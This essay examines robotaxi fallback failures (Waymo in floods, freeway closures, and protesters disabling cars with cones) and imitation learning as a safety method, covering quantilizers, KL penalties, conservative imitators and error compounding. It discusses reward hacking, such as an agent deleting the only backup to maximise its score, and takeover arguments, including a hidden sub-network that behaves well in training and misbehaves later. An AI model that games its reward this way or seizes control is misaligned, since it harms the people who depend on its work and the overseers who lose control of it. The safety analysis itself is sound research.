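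On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water, in one of the few lanes that were still passable, and made the traffic jam worse. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a rider who spent an hour and a half crossing the city in a Waymo that pulled over about ten times, and who couldn't reach the company's support staff. Each stop may have been reasonable, but together they left the rider stuck in a storm.

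A human driver on Oak Street would probably have followed other cars through the shallow lane or turned onto another street. But human judgement about water is unreliable. That same morning, firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city.

Waymo tracked the storm for hours and cut back its service before pausing it shortly after 11 a.m., according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The Oak Street car had stalled about 40 minutes earlier. When forecasters predicted more flooding the following week, Waymo paused its Bay Area service in advance, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. Pausing a whole service is also a fallback, and a company can use a forecast to do it hours before a car's cameras show deep water, when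 the car may have nowhere good to stop.

### Cars that didn't slow down

California banned Waymo from freeways after its cars kept going when they should have stopped or held back. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

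In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering a traffic break for the first time. Hogan didn't know what it was, but slowed down and stayed behind the police, and expects any other driver would do the same.

Waymo said that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. Its own record suggests a wider problem than the "largely isolated" episodes it described. It had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, and in a federal recall report in June it described more than a dozen drives into closed freeway work zones. Three cars entered the same closure on Highway 101, which also suggests a shared cause in their software.

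California's ban on Waymo freeway rides took effect on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. On 20 November it issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Hogan reports that the cars stayed in service because the remedy is a software update. Before California lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

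A designer can't fix both kinds of mistake by changing how readily cars stop, because on Oak Street the car needed to keep moving and on Highway 101 the cars needed to stay out. In both cases the software had to interpret the scene correctly.

### What the crash statistics leave out

These incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. According to Potter, the company claims that over the miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel, they have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had.

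Waymo itself made this comparison in its earlier published analyses. It divided the number of crashes by the miles driven and compared the result with rates for human drivers in the same cities, estimated largely from police reports. Those estimates are uncertain because people don't report every crash. But even if the human rate were half the estimate, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

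The figure covers only crashes that injure someone. It leaves out patients' longer waits for ambulances blocked by stalled cars, and the time other people lose in traffic. The December power cut would barely change it, even if every car in the fleet had stalled, unless the stalled cars caused such crashes.

### When a whole fleet stops

A rate per mile also doesn't show how many failures happen at once. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis stalls in traffic for 10 minutes a week. If the stalls come at random times, about one car is stalled at any moment, and other drivers go around it. If all 1,000 cars stall in the same 10 minutes, the weekly total is the same, but drivers who try to go around one stalled car soon meet another. A power cut or a storm can make many cars stall at once, just as a power surge can disable both channels in a car.

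Remote help can fail for the same reason, because a company employs enough staff for ordinary days. Suppose 20 people can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. On an ordinary day, each of the 1,000 cars needs help once every two hours, so the staff get 500 requests an hour and can easily handle them.

In a power cut, a moving car might need help 10 times an hour. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 10,000 requests an hour, but the staff can answer only 1,200. Cars stand still while they wait for an answer and send no new requests, so the number of moving cars falls until the staff can keep up. That happens at 1,200 / 10 = 120 moving cars, with the other 880 stopped.

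| Situation | Requests per moving car per hour | Staff | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.5 | 20 | About 8 | 1 minute |
| Power cut | 10 | 20 | 880 | 44 minutes |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 10 | 40 | 760 | 19 minutes |
| Power cut, a tenth of the requests | 1 | 20 | About 16 | 1 minute |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the collapse can be so sudden, and why adding staff may help less than reducing how often cars need help. Waymo took the second approach in its update after the power cut. A car that sends fewer requests makes more decisions without a human check, so it has to make those decisions well enough on its own.

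Real conditions can be worse than this model. Stopped cars create unusual situations for other cars, which then send more requests. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that some Waymo cars were blocking others during the power cut. Staff may then have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also suspects that companies in general have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many arrive at once.

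The same event can make cars need help and prevent them from contacting anyone. The December power cut took down mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. A car that asks for help therefore also needs something safe to do if nobody answers, such as leaving the traffic lane after a set time.

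Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. Under that proposal, a car might not count as Level 4, the level at which a car has to handle its own fallback, if it pauses in an active lane in a way no human driver would.

Under California rules announced in April 2026, emergency officials can electronically require a company to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This could keep working cars away from a fire, but it would do little about cars that have already stalled or lost their connection, and those may be the ones in the way in a large emergency.

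### Stopping a robotaxi on purpose

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could disable a driverless taxi by placing a traffic cone on its hood. With no driver to get out and lift the cone off, the car stayed where it was until someone else removed it.

The protesters relied on a fallback that started dependably and that anyone could trigger from the street, so they didn't need to hack anything. A predictable response helps pedestrians guess what a car will do next, but it helps people who want to stop the car just as much. Placing a cone takes seconds, while recovering the car may take a remote worker's attention or a visit from a crew. People who stopped many cars at once could also overload the remote staff.

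Keeping the trigger secret wouldn't work for long because people can find it by watching the cars, but designers can make each false alarm less disruptive. Remote staff could check the cameras and resolve simple cases quickly, with suspected tampering in a separate queue so that it doesn't delay emergencies. Before launch, a company could pay testers to trigger every fallback they can find and measure how long each stop lasts. Electronic triggers, such as California's emergency requests, need proof of who sent them, or a forged message could clear a district of robotaxis.

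Making the fallback itself less cautious is riskier. A car that could creep to the kerb with a cone on its hood would block less traffic, but the object on the hood could be a person. When Cruise's remote staff watched the video of the 2023 crash, they first saw the pedestrian on the hood.

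## Why would imitating people keep failures familiar?

Human drivers usually cope with a dark traffic light or a line of weaving police cars without a routine designed for it. A system that imitates people may share this competence, and its failures may also be limited. If the system does only what a person might do, an outcome that is very unlikely with people in control should stay very unlikely with the system in control.

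Imitation helps partly because people avoid many dangers that nobody has written down. A reward covers only what the designers thought to include, whereas demonstrations also reflect what people took care not to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) points out that if a demonstrator never causes some event, there may be an arbitrarily good reason. A faithful imitator avoids the event without knowing the reason.

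Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this reasoning to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few would accept extinction if they had, so a system that took control and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections. One is that "do this task optimally" is a simpler rule than "do it as a person would", so a learner might adopt the simpler rule and start by seizing resources. They reply that the learner has to fit all its data, and that even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure the task succeeds. Another objection is that a part of the network with its own goals might behave well during training and misbehave later. They expect training to gradually remove such a part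 because it doesn't make the imitation more accurate, but they concede that this is not conclusive. Their argument also concerns advanced imitators that are hard to tell from people, while simpler ones can drift away from human behaviour as small errors accumulate.

A system that imitates people perfectly does a job no better than they do. Designers usually want some improvement, so they need to know how much risk each departure from human behaviour adds.

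### Choosing from the best of what people do

Suppose an AI agent is scored on how many gigabytes of disk space it frees on a company's servers. Suppose also that human administrators choose among four actions when they do this job.

| Action | How often people choose it | Space freed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the temporary folder | 60% | 10 GB |
| Compress old logs | 30% | 40 GB |
| Move archives to cheaper storage | 9.9999% | 200 GB |
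| Delete the only backup | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million | 5,000 GB |

An agent that maximises its score deletes the backup every time. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* describes as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction *q* of human choices. It then picks one of these at random, in the same proportions as people would. With *q* = 0.1, it keeps the last two actions in the table, which together make up 10% of human choices.

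Let γ(*a*) be the probability that a person takes action *a*. The kept actions have a combined probability of *q*, and the quantilizer has to scale this up to 1, so it divides each probability by *q*. The other actions get a probability of 0. If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts. For every action, therefore,

*P*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*

With *q* = 0.1, no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it is under human control. The agent's chance of deleting the backup is at most one in 100,000 per choice, compared with one in a million for people. Over 1,000 choices, the chance of at least one deletion is at most 1%, compared with about 0.1% for people. This calculation assumes that the human rate is no higher than one in a million in every situation the agent meets, including situations created by its own earlier choices.

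The same limit applies to any hidden harm, so on average a quantilizer does at most 1/*q* times as much as people do. Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher average score. If a method made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as people do, and all the hidden harm lay in that action, the guarantee would fail. A method can therefore give each action a probability of at most γ(*a*)/*q*, and it scores highest by giving the best actions their maximum probability first, as a quantilizer does.

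Choosing *q* means weighing the score against the hidden harm. Suppose losing the backup does as much harm as freeing 10 million gigabytes does good.

| *q* | Chance of deleting the backup | Average space freed | Average value after subtracting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy people) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 38 GB | 28 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 200 GB | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 GB | −800 |
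| 0.000001 | Certain | 5,000 GB | About −10 million |

Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 frees almost no extra space, because the agent already moves archives nearly every time, but it makes the deletion ten times as likely. A designer who knew these figures would forbid the deletion. The quantilizer is meant for harms the designer hasn't thought of, which also makes it hard to know the best *q*.

The designer also needs to know how likely a person would be to give each answer. Jermyn suggests in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that these probabilities could come from a language model trained on human writing and prompted to describe how a good person would do the task. The system could draw several answers from the model and use the one with the highest score. Drawing 100 answers makes no answer more than 100 times as likely, but it takes 100 times the work. Jermyn doubts that the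 method is worth the extra work, because it gains power by choosing rarer answers, which are further from the ordinary behaviour that people trust.

### Harm that takes several steps

The limit of 1/*q* applies to a single choice. If a disaster requires *n* unusual actions in a row and the system quantilizes each one separately, the disaster can be up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely as it would be with a person acting. For example, an agent permanently loses files only if it deletes both the originals and their backup. If it is ten times as likely as a person to do each, it may be 100 times as likely to do both.

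In every row of the next table, people cause the disaster once in a million attempts, and *q* is 0.1.

| Unusual actions needed | How often people take each one | Limit if the system quantilizes each action | Limit if it quantilizes the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
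| 6 | 1 in 10 | No limit | 1 in 100,000 |

In the last row, each action is fairly ordinary. If each also scores highest at its step, the agent takes all six every time, although a person would take all six only once in a million attempts.

Quantilizing whole plans restores the original limit but loses most of the improvement. Suppose a task consists of 1,000 separate choices between two options, and people pick the better one half the time. A system that quantilizes each choice at *q* = 0.1 gets all 1,000 right. The best tenth of complete human plans average only about 528 right choices, because few plans get much more than half the choices right by chance.

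In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Kosoy (2018) looks for a middle way by assuming that the unknown harm adds up step by step. A computer can then find the best policy for a task with many steps about as easily as in ordinary optimisation. The assumption fits a robot that scratches the floor a little with each movement better than it fits a disaster that depends on a particular combination of actions.

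### When quantilizing beats copying

In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits a system's true performance into the score its designer wrote down and a hidden part, good or bad, that the designer left out. Carey assumes that the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most some number *k*, which means that demonstrators may forget to state a rule but have to follow it. The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

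| Possible hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | Quantilize | Quantilizer's average score − *k*/*q* |
| Losses up to *c*, gains of any size | Maximise the score or copy people, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − *c*, or people's average score − *k* |
| Losses and gains of any size | Copy people | People's average score − *k* |

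Hidden gains matter because they can mask hidden losses. Suppose administrators who move archives occasionally lose vital records, while those who compress logs occasionally notice a break-in. For people, the two effects may balance out, so the average hidden loss is zero. A quantilizer that almost always moves archives would still lose records but would rarely notice break-ins, so its average hidden loss would be greater than zero.

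Carey concludes in *When to use quantilization* that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. It also requires that everything important appear in the score or the demonstrations, and that the system not make hidden benefits rarer. Carey doubts that a fully general, autonomous task meets these conditions, because its long-term effects could be very good or very bad. He considers imitation the only strategy with a guarantee for such a task.

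Carey also tested quantilizers in three computer games where maximising the score leads to bad play. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right, so a maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by behaviour cloning from the highest-scoring recordings of people playing, so they selected whole runs instead of single actions.

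Quantilizers outperformed the maximiser at the intended task in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the players only in Hopper, with *q* = 0.01. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This does not match the theory well, because the guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, one of those two games. However, the guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one from a limited number of recordings.

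### Penalising departures from human behaviour

Developers more often use a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. During reinforcement learning, the policy π earns its usual reward minus λ times its *KL divergence* from a human-like base policy β:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/β(*a*))

The sum covers all actions, the logarithm is natural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical, and it grows especially fast when π often takes an action that β almost never takes, because the ratio inside the logarithm is then very large.

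Consider two policies for the car dazzled by low sun. Each moves 10 percentage points of probability away from what human drivers do.

| | Base policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Hold speed | 49.9999% | 39.9999% | 45% |
| Accelerate hard | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| Probability moved | | 10 points | 10 points |
| KL divergence | | 0.02 | 1.06 |

Policy A shifts probability between two common actions, while policy B accelerates into glare 100,000 times as often as people do. Policy B's penalty is about 50 times as large as policy A's. If people never accelerated into glare, policy B's divergence from human behavior would be infinite.

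Under a limit on *total variation distance*, the amount of probability moved, the two policies would count as equally human. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this limit works badly even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. Under this limit, a policy trained to maximise reward raises the probability of only the actions with the highest reward. If hard acceleration had the highest reward, all 10 points would go to it.

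The KL penalty protects well only if it is heavy enough. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each action a probability proportional to β(*a*)*e*^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the action's reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no action becomes more than *e*^(1/λ) times as likely as under the base policy. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.43, that limit is about 10 times, the same as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 times, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy could rise to about one in 45.

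Larger rewards weaken the limit in the same way. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues found in experiments that once a system discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, a fixed penalty effectively stopped influencing it. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the system never learned anything useful. They switched to a fixed budget for the total divergence, which no reward can override. But the budget has to be small to keep rare actions rare, since policy B needs a budget of only 1.06 to accelerate in one case out of ten.

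The best-known use of the penalty is in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a base policy to predict text, most of it written by people. They then improve the policy by reinforcement learning, using the penalty to keep the new version close to the base. In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote that all the leading language models were trained this way. The penalty protects less when the base policy is only a learned model of people, because such a model gives some probability to things no person would do.

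Developers usually apply the penalty to each token (a word or part of a word), but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues recommend looking at the total divergence. A divergence of 0.02 per token, as small as policy A's, adds up to 10 over a 500-token answer. With a total of 10, a policy could always give an answer that the base policy would give once in 22,000 attempts.

### Asking when the models disagree

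Quantilizers and KL penalties both assume that designers have a good description of what people do. The *conservative imitator* of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda starts without one. It learns while it works, and asks a human demonstrator when it is unsure. It keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that reflects how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far. At every step, the imitator does the following:

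1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. If the models disagree, these add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

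Suppose the imitator is driving toward low sun, has four models and uses α = 0.05.

| | Weight | Slow down | Continue | Pull over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 30% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model C | 9% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Model D (dropped) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Lowest of A, B and C | | 70% | 10% | 0% |

The bottom row adds up to 80%, so the imitator asks for help 20% of the time. As long as the correct model is among those it keeps, it never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Including the demonstrator's answers, each action is at most 1.2 times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator alone. If model A is correct, the car continues 12% of the time instead of 10%. For any single step, this factor is at most 1 plus the probability of asking, a much tighter bound than the quantilizer's factor of 10.

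These small increases can still multiply over a long run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's main theorem shows that if an event would have been extremely unlikely over the whole run with the demonstrator in control, it stays unlikely with the imitator in control. They also prove that the imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often, though it may never stop completely. Earlier guarantees for imitation learning assumed that the world restarts after each attempt. These results don't need restarts, so they also apply when mistakes can't be undone.

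The theorem's limits are too loose for engineering. Suppose an imitator has two possible actions, a prior weight of 50% on the correct model and α = 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the formula limits an event's probability under the imitator to less than 100% only if its probability under the demonstrator is below 1 in a number with more than 200,000 digits. The theorem still shows that a limit exists and that it shrinks toward zero as the event becomes rarer under human control.

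A toy simulation illustrates how the method might behave. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three fussy clients and tells colleagues what kind of restaurant each client wants. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations no longer follow the usual pattern. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the demonstrator.

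In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. It asked at 1.5% of all steps, or about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps per run at which a client wanted a restaurant. At the other steps, there was nothing to decide. The imitator was also cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the models it kept gave one combination for the second client probabilities from 11% to 44%, so it chose that combination by itself only 11% of the time.

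The simulation's list included the correct model from the start, which made the task easier. The proofs also require this, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic because no computer model matches a person exactly. Designers also have to set α well below the correct model's initial weight, which they don't know. If α is too high, the imitator may drop the correct model, and if it is very low, the imitator keeps so many models that it asks constantly.

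The conservative imitator could also serve as the base policy for a KL penalty. Because it never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action, a policy that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator also stays within that divergence of the demonstrator. In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues knew of no practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model. Comparing several separately trained networks might be a start, but the researchers were reluctant to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic.

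### What the argument takes for granted

Keeping a system's behaviour close to people's helps only if those people act safely. Suppose drivers run a red light on 8% of recorded trips, and these trips are the fastest. A quantilizer that ranks trips by speed, with *q* = 0.1, will run red lights on 80% of its trips without breaking its guarantee. Other drivers would recognise the failure but see it ten times as often as with human drivers. The conservative imitator would run red lights at about the human rate, and asking for help wouldn't correct this, because the person who answers has the same habit.

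The bad outcome must also be rare among people, and designers may not have enough data to know whether it is. Carey's Hopper data contained 3,835 runs. If none of them had included a particular blunder, a designer could be 95% confident only that people commit it in fewer than about 1 run in 1,300. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could then still commit it in up to about 1 run in 130. Showing that a blunder happens less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without one. The recordings also have to come from conditions like those the system will face, since drivers who rarely brake too late on dry roads may often do so on ice.

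Finally, the argument gives a limit only on how likely an action is, but the damage also depends on how fast and how powerful the system is. A person who makes 1,000 decisions a day and blunders once in a million decisions will blunder about once every three years. A perfect imitator of that person that makes 1,000 decisions a second will blunder about every 17 minutes. An administrator who types a wrong command may damage one server, while an agent with access to 10,000 servers may damage them all before anyone notices.

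Extra power may also take the system beyond anything the demonstrations cover. Cohen and Hutter rely on the fact that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, but nobody has had a realistic chance to, so history is weak evidence about what a person, or a copy of one, would do if given one. Their best reply is that imitation copies the limits of human ability as well as human intentions. If a system imitates a person writing a story about an AI that takes over the world, the story won't contain a plan that works, because the person couldn't have devised one.

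This reply works for a pure imitator running at human speed. It is weaker for a thousand copies working together day and night, and weaker still for a system trained to outperform the people it learned from.

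## When does an imitator fail in ways no person would?

An imitator fails in familiar ways only while it behaves like the people it copies. A trained network does this most reliably in situations that the demonstrations cover, and its own mistakes can lead it into situations that they don't.

### How small mistakes grow

Suppose a cloned driver steers slightly too far to the right. The car is now closer to the kerb than any car in the recordings, so the policy has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake, which may take the car closer still. A human driver would steer back, but the recordings rarely show this correction because careful drivers rarely drift this far.

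In 2010 Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be how often the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, measured in situations the demonstrator reaches. Let *T* be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. On average, the policy's total cost then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

*T*²ε

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps, the limit is 100² × 0.0001 = 1 expected error per run. If mistakes never led to further mistakes, it would be 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Making the run ten times as long raises the first figure to 100 but the second only to 0.1.

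*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal reason for the square. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a policy that is then completely lost gets all the remaining steps wrong. Over 100 steps, this adds up to about 0.5 expected errors, half the limit. About 99 runs in 100 contain no errors and the other contains about 50, so a few dozen test runs could easily miss the problem.

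On some tasks, an imitator's total error grows with the square of the run's length, but on others it grows more slowly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues, who found that the error may not grow with length if the policy learns by minimising −log π(*a* | *o*), the usual training loss in behaviour cloning. This is consistent with the older limit because it starts from a stricter measure of training error than the share of wrong actions. The result suits systems that choose from a fixed list, such as words or chess moves, where a policy can match the demonstrator's choice exactly.

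A steering angle can take any value, so a policy almost never matches the demonstrator's angle exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with continuous actions like this, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If each step multiplied the error by 1.1, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

Their result holds even when the machine is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves, and the demonstrator acts smoothly and consistently. The proof uses two machines that the demonstrations don't contain enough information to distinguish. Each has its own demonstrator, whose corrections keep that machine stable but would destabilise the other. A policy that did nothing would keep both machines stable, but it wouldn't be imitating either demonstrator. A policy that does imitate will destabilise one of the machines. The theorem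 shows only that such machines exist, so it may not apply to a given robot.

In a simulation of one such machine, random commands, or none at all, eventually worked better than every learned policy. The errors were larger at first, but the machine's stability kept them from building up.

Some common techniques slow the growth. These include *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before using new sensor data, and *diffusion policies*, which generate actions partly at random. Demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically why chunking and more exploratory demonstrations work. However, chunking can delay a robot's response to people nearby. If it commits to eight actions at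 ten per second, it can't react for up to 0.8 seconds when someone steps in front of it.

### Letting the demonstrator correct mistakes

The best-known remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations that the policy gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call their version DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

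1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let it act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again and repeat.

If the resulting policy makes mistakes at rate ε in the situations it reaches by itself, and a single mistake adds at most *u* to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards, then the total extra cost is at most *uT*ε. This bound grows in proportion to *T* as long as mistakes are easy to correct. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise proves that asking the demonstrator can't beat behaviour cloning on the worst tasks.

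Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game set on a track floating in space, a cloned driver kept falling off, and more laps from a human expert didn't help because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the driver stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program trained to imitate it sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration showed how to get out, whereas a person would have tried jumping. With DAgger, the imitator learned to get unstuck and covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in an average level.

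DAgger is harder to use with a human demonstrator. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, point out that people have to label recorded situations without seeing the effects of their labels. Someone looking at a still picture may know that a car should turn left but not by how much, and policies trained on such labels tend to be unstable. Standard DAgger also lets a half-trained policy run until it fails, which can be dangerous with a real robot.

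Ablett and colleagues have the person take control during the run, so that they feel the effect of each correction immediately. Constant watching is tiring and people react late, so the system also predicts failures, stops the robot and prompts the person to confirm or reject the prediction. This only works for tasks slow enough to pause, such as moving objects on a table, and not for driving on a motorway.

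### Recording recoveries in advance

Demonstrators can also show recoveries before the policy runs, but they have to get into trouble first. In *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024), software adds a disturbance to the demonstrator's commands while they work. It calculates which disturbance would push the machine most directly toward a collision, varies the strength at random, and records how the demonstrator responds.

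In the hardware test, a person used a game controller to fly a small drone between obstacles. The team then flew each learned policy five times in each of four obstacle layouts, two of which were new to it. An ordinary cloned policy crashed in 11 of its 20 flights. The policy trained with disturbances crashed in none of its 20, though that result is compatible with a crash rate of up to about 14%.

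The direction of the disturbance matters. In simulation, random disturbances didn't make the policies safer, presumably because they seldom brought the machine close to danger. Strength matters too. As the maximum disturbance to a simulated ground robot rose from 20% to 60% of its steering range, its collision rate fell from 19% to 7%, but its safe runs became about 6% less efficient. Disturbances that are too strong put the machine in positions that even the demonstrator can't recover from. The method also needs a model of how the machine moves and a definition of failure, so it can't prepare a policy for dangers that nobody has specified.

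The team also tried a safety filter on the ordinary cloned policy. In an aircraft simulator, a filter with perfect information kept the plane on the runway, but the policy couldn't get back to the centre line, like the car stuck on the side strip in Geiger and Straehle's example. The policy trained on recoveries turned back earlier and returned to the centre.

### Searching for a way back

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, train a robot to find its own recoveries. They train two further networks on the demonstrations and the robot's practice runs. One predicts the result of a series of actions, and the other scores how closely that result resembles situations in the demonstrations. At each step, an ordinary cloned policy proposes a plan of eight actions. The system uses the two networks to test many small changes to the plan and adjusts it toward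 those that score best. It then carries out the first action and plans again.

On 12 simulated tasks, such as lifting a can and opening a door, this worked better than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. Giving the diffusion policy five to ten times as many didn't close the gap, and its performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations. More recordings of smooth, successful work don't show what to do after a slip.

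The method needs practice runs in which the robot makes mistakes. It also weakens the original reason for imitating people. The search looks for actions that lead to situations like those a demonstrator reaches, but a person might not choose those actions. A robot arm might recover from a poor grip with a quick twist that nobody standing next to it expects, though this hardly matters if the robot is in a cage.

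### Assurance that a task will succeed

A stricter approach is to let a policy act only where it can be expected to finish the job. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) say a policy shouldn't run without *task success assurance*, the assurance that the robot will carry out the task as it learned it from demonstrations.

To find out where a policy succeeds, the researchers build a simulated copy of the workspace from photographs and run the policy about 500 times per task, moving objects and disturbing the robot's movements. About 40% of these runs fail. They then train a network to predict the lowest safety score the robot will get during the rest of the run. The score depends on whether the robot can see the object, whether the view resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. They use the lowest score because dropping a glass once ruins a run, even if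 the rest goes well. If the prediction for the next action is negative, the system adjusts the action in small steps until the prediction is positive.

In tests with displaced objects, the policies alone completed 20 to 25% of runs on two tasks: picking a particular sweet from a cluttered table and putting an object in a bowl. With the safeguard, they completed every run, including 50 per task on a real robot. Some baseline figures can't be exact, since 25% of 50 runs is 12.5, but the improvement is too large for that to matter much.

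"Assurance" is still a strong word for these results. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The claim also applies only to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations, beyond which the network's predictions become unreliable. The simulated copy also slightly overestimated success, predicting it for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

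### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A policy can also predict human actions accurately by relying on the wrong clue. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light and the braking nearly always go together in the recordings, so a policy that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, and it will predict the recorded actions well. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a policy that waits for the light never brakes. An otherwise identical policy that can't see the dashboard drives better because it has to watch for pedestrians.

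A robot can make the same mistake with objects. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl.

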